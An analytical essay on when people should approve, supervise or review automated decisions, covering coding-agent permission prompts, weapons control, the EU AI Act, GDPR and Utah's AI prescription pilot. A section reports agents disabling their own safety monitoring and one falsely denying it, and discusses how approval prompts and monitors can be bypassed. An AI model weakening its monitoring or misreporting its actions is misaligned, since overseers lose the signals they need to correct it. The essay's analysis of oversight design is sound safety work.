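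Experienced users may also have been inclined to delegate from the start, given how heavily they used the agent. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges other explanations, including that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it. A lawyer or doctor may need as much expertise to check an agent's work as to do it.

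The figures on permission prompts support the less flattering reading, at least for people who still receive prompts. Users accepted 93% of them according to Anthropic's earlier account of automatic mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 account. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The percentage alone doesn't show that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of proposed actions if one in 100 were objectionable.

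A quarter of interactive sessions began with the approval prompts bypassed. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that they use their judgment when the question is big enough to interest them. If so, it would be better to ask for one real judgment on a plan than for 200 separate approvals, provided that the plan describes the risky steps more specifically than "delete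 old branches".

### What would settle it

To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions users stop as well as how often they interrupt. The table shows two invented users, each with 1,000 turns, 20 of which include a harmful action.

| | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 15 | 2 |
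| Harmful actions that went ahead | 5 | 18 |

Both users have an interruption rate of 9%, the same as experienced users in the study. But the second user does no better than someone interrupting at random, who would stop an average of 1.8 of the 20 harmful actions (20 × 0.09).

Researchers would have to compare this figure across levels of experience, on tasks of similar difficulty, and follow the same people over time. Because harmful actions are rare, researchers would probably have to plant harmless imitations of them in the sessions of consenting users. It would also help to know whether users had the agent's window open and how long they took to intervene after a bad step.

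Anthropic has published one comparison of actual harm, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in automatic mode. This is better evidence than approval rates, but it covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged automatic sessions at three times the rate of manual ones, serious harm would be more common in automatic mode overall. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task. The comparison is between human approval and a second AI model, so it does not show how well people supervise.

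Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts. It sells the agent, and it advertises that automatic mode lets the agent work for longer and that business customers who adopt it complete about 25% more code changes. In February it described people who give up prompts as active monitors, and in August it said that people who keep them click by habit. Both descriptions could be true, but both also favor fewer prompts. Outsiders cannot easily check either, because Anthropic holds the records.

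Anthropic nevertheless reports that, in a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, an early version of its automatic mode let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also says that switching to automatic mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

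### Which actions still need a person?

OpenAI sells several agents with different rules on confirmation. Its general-purpose agents, called dots, launched in September 2026 and work continuously in the background. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what their dots may do on their own and can add custom rules, and the system runs a separate check before a dot acts. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that dots use read-only tools when they look for ways to help without being asked. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he approved.

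Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service for dots, have a stricter rule. The user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed.

ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product that operates websites for the user, combines approval with supervision. According to OpenAI's help pages, it asks for confirmation before high-impact actions and has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it on certain sites. For OpenAI's workspace agents, which automate work for teams, The Decoder reports that users decide when an agent needs permission.

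| Product | When a person must approve or watch | What the user can decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in automatic mode | When the agent asks, or after repeated blocks | What the second model should trust, block or allow |
| Dots buying through ChatGPT Wallet | Every purchase | What else the dot may do by itself |
| ChatGPT agent | High-impact actions; supervision on certain sites | Which accounts and apps to connect |
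| Workspace agents | Whenever the user has required it, for example before sending email | Tools, data and when to ask |

These rules differ even for the same action. Futurism reported that OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 agent, was supposed to ask before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email. When ChatGPT agent launched later that year, PC Gamer reported that it required permission for purchases but active supervision for email. For workspace agents, approval of emails is optional. An email can do more damage than a small purchase, so the severity of possible harm does not fully explain the pattern. Purchases are easier to approve because each has a price and a clear moment of commitment, and the user can quickly see what they are agreeing to.

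Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents make even purchases without approving each one, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A commander sets similar limits for a drone before releasing it, and both cases raise the question of whether one early judgment can cover every later case.

### Approvers, observers and people who intervene

In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a scale that describes this change by the user's role. Anthropic cites it as defining five levels of autonomy, from a user who is an operator to one who is an observer. The approver, one level below the observer, still answers requests from an agent that otherwise works alone. The observer watches an agent that doesn't need answers.

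The scale defines autonomy by how people and agents work together, so the same model can be at different levels in different products. A Claude Code user can switch between the two roles by changing a setting. Like the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", these roles do not show whether the user is paying attention.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, classifies human interventions partly by how much mental effort they take, using the example of a car that parks itself. The simplest intervention is to pause the car while small children walk past, then let it resume. A driver who sees that the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree could take over the steering for a while. With more thought, the driver could let the car keep steering but make it turn further from the tree this time.

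The taxonomy has a parallel series of interventions for systems that make case-by-case decisions, such as choosing job applicants or ordering stock. A person can reject a decision, modify it, or change the data or thresholds behind it. In both series, more demanding interventions include testing a change, changing how the system will handle certain future cases, and influencing several connected processes at once.

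Herrmann defines an intervention as a temporary change, after which the automated system takes over again without the user having to switch it back. By his definition, an emergency stop is not an intervention, because it ends the process. Likewise, a Claude Code user who interrupts to correct a misunderstanding is intervening, while one who clicks "don't ask again" is reconfiguring the system. Reconfiguring is easier to do and to forget, and it affects every later session in which the rule applies.

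Being "able to intervene" can mean anything from having a stop button to being able to correct a single step. A supervisor with only a stop button may hesitate to use it, because stopping the agent throws away an hour of useful work. If the supervisor can pause the agent, change one instruction and let it continue, a false alarm wastes little work, so they can act on weaker suspicions.

Herrmann also thinks that people should not have to monitor AI in detail or intervene routinely. If a system requires either, someone should replace or reconfigure it. He wants an interface that shows the user selected parts of the process and suggests interventions. This is sensible for a tool that people use all day, but the cockpit studies found that people with little to do monitor poorly. A system that seldom needs intervention would have to use good alerts to regain its supervisor's attention.

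### When agents weaken their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened the company's safety monitoring during internal coding tasks, and that one then falsely denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that the company did not class the incidents among its most severe.

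When agents stop reporting problems, supervisors lose the signs of trouble they need to know when to intervene. This is a serious problem even if the agents did not intend to escape oversight. A supervisor with a working stop button then has no reason to use it, and may not notice that anything has changed, because an agent that has stopped reporting problems looks the same as one that has none to report.

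Approval is less vulnerable than monitoring to a loss of contact with the person overseeing the agent, because the action has to wait for that person. If contact is lost, an agent that needs approval stops and someone soon complains, whereas a monitored agent carries on.

This advantage depends on how developers build the approval system. A prompt offers no protection if the agent can change its own permissions, or if the user has allowed the relevant kind of command in advance. A false summary can also mislead an approver who relies on the agent's description of its next action. Anthropic's automatic mode partly addresses this by showing the second model only the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's explanations. By default, it also blocks actions that would disable logging or change the agent's permissions.

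OpenAI says it is working to make monitoring harder for its models to disable. Developers can also give supervision some of the protection that approval has by running the monitor where the agent cannot alter it, and by making the agent pause whenever the monitor stops reporting until a person permits it to continue.

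## Should the requirement depend on what is being decided?

Few people want the same form of control over every machine. A gun could not defend a base against rockets if a person had to approve each shot. But if the only requirement were that someone could intervene, software could refuse a thousand loans without anyone reading an application. An obvious compromise is to require a person to judge each decision for some actions, and only to be ready to intervene for the rest. Makers of AI agents already do this when they ask users to confirm purchases but not file edits. The difficulty is deciding which actions belong in each group, and why.

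### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini offer the most detailed compromise for weapons in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They reject the Dutch "wider loop" as too permissive, but they think a ban on all autonomy would be too strict because it would outlaw defences such as Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming shells and rockets and have met little ethical or legal objection.

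In their view, people who control a weapon have three roles. They must act as a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. They must be involved closely enough for a court to hold someone criminally responsible. And they, not the machine, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. These roles roughly match the arguments from unforeseen facts, responsibility and dignity. The degree of control may vary from weapon to weapon, but must always be enough for people to fulfill all three roles.

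The model consists of "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon and its use:

- **What** the mission is: defence or attack, against targets that planners have already chosen or targets that turn up later, with or without people in them.
- **Where** it takes place: how quickly the surroundings change, and whether civilians, friendly forces or the enemy's own autonomous systems are present.
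- **How** the weapon works: in particular, whether it loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, all of which make it harder to predict.

The "then" part sets the human role, using a slightly modified version of Noel Sharkey's five levels. By default, a person must choose the target. A weapon may operate with less control only if states have agreed on an exception for that kind of weapon and use.

| Situation | Minimum human role | Reason |
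|---|---|---|
| No agreed exception applies | Choose the target | Uncertainty about how the weapon will behave |
| Planners chose the target beforehand | Approve the attack | The person only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed |
| The target is or contains people, in a place without civilians, such as a desert | Approve the attack | Someone must check for soldiers who are wounded or surrendering |
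| The weapon only defends against objects with no people in them | Supervise, with a veto | Attacks may come too fast for approval, and the weapon does not target people |

Loitering, learning and swarming count against an exception, so the commander's loitering drone would be unlikely to qualify for one.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject weapons that nobody supervises after activation, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of targets is still clearly a human one. Like Norway in Geneva, they hold that an operator who attacks a particular line of tanks has chosen the targets, even if each missile picks its own tank. In one mode, the British Brimstone missile searches a "kill box" the operator has marked out and attacks what it finds there. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for this mode, because no person chose the vehicle it hits. They note that an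 early version of the missile, which had only this mode, was incompatible with Britain's rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let a person select the target with a laser.

The exception for rocket defence depends on both the lack of time and the fact that the targets carry no people. Lack of time alone could not justify it, because an army could then build ever faster offensive weapons and argue that nobody had time to approve their attacks. But a supervisor with half a second to veto a shot can hardly act as a fail-safe. The gun's narrow limits, which Amoroso and Tamburrini already accept as a reason in rare cases, would justify the exception better.

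### Oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a less demanding default. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, schools, lenders and police forces use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, stop the system, and disregard or reverse its output in a particular case. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

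Article 14 mainly requires readiness to intervene, since nobody has to examine every output. It covers information, understanding and the power to stop the system, but does not specify how much time the overseer must have.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. According to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, this is because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person identified.

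The word "separately" is important. Suppose each checker confirms 20% of false matches. Two checkers who judge independently would both confirm only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but if the second always agrees with the first, the rate stays at 20%. The real figure would probably lie in between, because both checkers can mistake a strong resemblance for a match.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these settings a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception reduces the burden on authorities where a mistake could be especially serious for the person.

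These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include biometric identification, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

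### Decisions about a particular person

Data protection law comes closer to per-decision judgment. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of credit. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

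In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for companies to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer produced, so that the decision would not count as "solely" automated. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had little protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing.

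The ruling applies the requirement at the point where the outcome is actually settled, as Davidovic's example of the prosecutor and the missing video suggests it should. But a lender can draw on a score more or less strongly, so it would help to know how often the lender departs from it. Douer and Meyer's measure of human contribution captures something close to this.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a token signature is not enough. The Act also lets organisations automate more of their significant decisions, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Organisations that automate a decision must tell the person affected and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention.

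Review on request differs from approval and supervision because the affected person decides whether a human looks at the case. It can work well for a refused loan, which a bank can still grant a week later, but it works badly for people who do not know that software made the decision, or who are too ill or busy to complain.

### Nuclear launch

Governments have insisted that humans make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them.

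The joint statement covers only the decision itself and has no means of verification. The American policy also covers the information that reaches the president. A president who makes the final choice after software has wrongly reported an attack is in much the same position as Davidovic's prosecutor.

A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, yet neither government treated lack of time as a reason to automate the launch. Most people accept automation for rocket-defence guns, whose crews also have very little time. The difference is that the rocket will land if the crew waits, while a country whose president waits can probably still retaliate with missiles from submarines. Launching in response to a false alarm, on the other hand, would start a nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American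 missiles was false.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a requirement that changes as evidence accumulates. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system checks the person's identity and existing prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug or change a treatment. State officials agreed not to enforce some licensing rules so that the system could eventually authorise renewals by itself.

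The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Oversight relaxes in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
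3. After that, doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

In all three phases, the system must refer unclear or risky cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

Some accounts describe a stricter test than the one in the signed agreement. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement counts patients, not renewals, and does not divide the count by drug class. Its drug list has at least nine classes, so Dinsmore's version would require at least 2,250 reviews.

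The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. If doctors found no errors among 250 patients, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.2%, by the same calculation as for a supervisor's drills. But the list contains about 190 drugs. If each had the same number of patients, only about four of the 250 would be taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, three drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. Finding no errors among those four would leave an upper bound of 53% for these drugs. Real patients are not spread evenly across the list, but the overall bound can still be low when very few patients taking a particular drug have been reviewed.

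In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, so a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

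The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because a second doctor looked only at the renewals that the first had questioned, so second opinions could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and neither doctor would accept about 22. In the third phase, all 22 would go straight to the pharmacy, and a 10% sample would include about two of them. The 22 patients would not necessarily be harmed, since a doctor may want a laboratory result that turns out to be normal. After about three months, the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the known disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. It also reported that there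 was not yet robust evidence of benefits.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, partly because patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The state's AI office replied to similar criticism in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that doctors often renew prescriptions from a queue, with little individual review. If so, the pilot may replace human judgment that was already limited. But the office conceded that missing medical records matter most for the long-term conditions that the pilot covers.

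In August the pilot was still in its first phase. A doctor had to authorise every renewal, so the results provide little evidence of how safe the system will be without that authorisation.

### What divides the cases

| Action | Can people undo a mistake? | Number of cases | Time available | Judges a particular person? | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing at a rocket | No, but little is lost | Sometimes many at once | Seconds | No | Veto at most |
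| Nuclear launch | No | Almost none | Minutes | No | Approval |
| Acting on a face match | Partly | Potentially many | Varies | Yes | Two people verify, with exceptions |
| Refusing credit | Usually | Very many | Days | Yes | Human decision, or review on request |
| Renewing a prescription | Not always | Many | Hours or days | Partly | Approval at first, sampling later |

No single factor explains the whole division. Irreversibility is a strong reason to require approval before a nuclear launch, but hitting a rocket with a shell is also irreversible. The difference is how much people lose if the action turns out to be wrong. Whether a machine is judging a particular person helps explain the rules on credit and face matching, but not those on nuclear launch, which would kill huge numbers of people without judging any of them individually.

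The requirement should also depend on how much harm waiting could do. Requiring approval is safest where doing nothing is safe, which is usually true of a nuclear launch and almost never true of a gun under rocket attack. Prescriptions are harder because either a wrong approval or a delay can hurt the patient. An unsuitable drug may cause bleeding, while a late renewal may leave someone without heart medicine.

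For harms that people can compare, reviewing each case is worthwhile if

***p* × *c* × *H* > *D***

where *p* is the chance that the machine's action is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, *H* is the average harm from a wrong action, and *D* is the cost of one review, including any delay. Suppose that 3% of renewals are wrong, a doctor catches half of these, and each wrong renewal does $1,000 of harm on average. A review then prevents $15 of harm, so it is worth doing if it costs $10.

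The formula does not include the number of cases. A million renewals would need a million reviews, but each review would still prevent $15 of harm for $10. High volume is a reason for less review only if reviewers are scarce or have so many cases that they catch fewer mistakes. Both problems are common, but neither changes what is at stake for each patient.

### Who classifies the action?

A rule that sets different requirements for different kinds of action works only if someone classifies each action correctly. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war had classified them as missiles, so limiting an exemption to defence against uncrewed objects would not have protected the crews.

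Actions are also hard to classify in advance. Utah's office said that the drug list excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but its memorandum proposed a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list. In July 2026, two years after the AI Act became law, the European Commission was still producing draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The SCHUFA case was a dispute about whether a score counts as a decision.

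Defenders of the compromise can reply that people classify kinds of action without time pressure and can correct their mistakes. After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. For the three clot-preventing drugs, it proposed regular visits, as well as screening questions before each renewal, with the case going to a doctor if there was any sign of bleeding. A strict default also helps, because it requires a human judgment for any action that nobody has classified. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model has this advantage over the ICRC's proposal, which would ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people but allow others under constraints.

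This reply is much weaker when the machine does the classifying while it runs. Doctronic's system decides which cases are complex enough for a doctor, just as a second AI model decides which of a coding agent's actions to block. Doctronic's system seems more cautious than necessary so far, since doctors considered 31% of its referrals excessive. But doctors also wanted more information on 9% of the renewals it recommended.

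Rules are more reliable if they depend on facts that people can check beforehand, such as whether a drug is on the list or a payment is above $100. "Clinical complexity" and "incoming missile" require interpretation, and the machine may get that wrong in exactly the cases where a person is most needed.

### Do exceptions grow?

An organisation that has accepted one exception has reason to want another, because human review is slow and expensive. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which people approve one use of AI in healthcare and soon find themselves with far more of it than they expected. By then, Utah had allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists two further pilots by October, from Nolla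 and August AI. The newer pilots include initial prescriptions for acne, according to the medical blog post *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026).

If tests show that the system handles one blood-pressure drug well, adding a similar drug may be sensible. Expansion becomes a problem when the original reason for an exception doesn't cover the new case. Utah's first pilot relied on a licensed professional having already examined the patient and chosen the drug. That isn't true of a first prescription for acne, so the evidence from renewals does little to support extending the exception to it.

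People have also narrowed some exceptions, as with flecainide and the Brimstone. *Filling the Empty Box*, which presents an earlier version of Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, suggested that a veto might be enough for any weapon with only defensive functions. Two years later they limited this to defence against objects, which excludes an automated gun that defends a border by shooting at people.

Several safeguards can slow the growth of exceptions. Utah's agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to another 12, so officials have to decide again whether to keep it. The state can also end it at any time. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states notify one another when they depart from the default and explain which agreed exception applies. They distrust relying on national rules alone, partly because the American directive on autonomy in weapons let senior officials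 override its limits.

Their proposal's weak point is that states would first have to adopt the strict default. The governments that met in Geneva in 2026 could not even agree to negotiate a treaty, and without one there is no international rule that would need exceptions. A legislature or a company can impose a strict default on itself much more easily, though it may worry about competitors that do not.

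Exceptions can also weaken responsibility. Under the Utah agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline a provider merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI system handled. The named prescriber may therefore never have considered the patient. Patients can still sue, and the AI office has proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Deleting it would put responsibility on the company, which chose to automate the decision and can afford to test the system.

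### Does dignity yield to volume?

If dignity entitles people to have another person consider their case, they are owed this even when there are a million cases. A compromise that gives human attention to rare decisions but only samples common ones seems to conflict with that entitlement, because someone would lose the right simply by having a common problem.

The dignity argument covers only machines that judge or select people, so much high-volume automation does not conflict with it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model reflects this limit by requiring at least human approval before a weapon attacks people. Sharkey would not accept mere approval, and the case of an operator with hundreds of targets to approve supports his view.

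Legal systems already require less individual judgment in some areas where there are many cases to decide. Many countries issue speeding fines on camera evidence, with little or no individual consideration, and drivers who want a human judgment must go to court to get one. The GDPR's safeguards and the UK's new rules work in a similar way. This is reasonable when the penalty is modest and reversible and the person can easily object, but someone killed by a weapon cannot object. A defender of the dignity argument should therefore say that an army without enough people to consider its human targets must attack fewer of them, and accept the military disadvantage.

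Another way to reduce the conflict is to automate only favourable decisions. Doctronic's system can recommend a renewal, but when it finds a reason not to renew, the case goes to a doctor. So even in the third phase, the system should not itself turn a patient down on medical grounds. A bank could similarly let software approve loans and leave every refusal to employees. Far fewer cases would need a person, and nobody would lose something important because of a machine's judgment alone.

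For prescriptions, however, the more dangerous errors are among those the system renews. A mistaken renewal can cause serious bleeding, while an unnecessary referral usually takes some of the patient's time. If doctors see only the cases that the system declines to renew, they protect patients from an impersonal refusal but miss the mistaken renewals. To guard against both, the state would have to send every case to a doctor or keep the riskiest drugs off the list.
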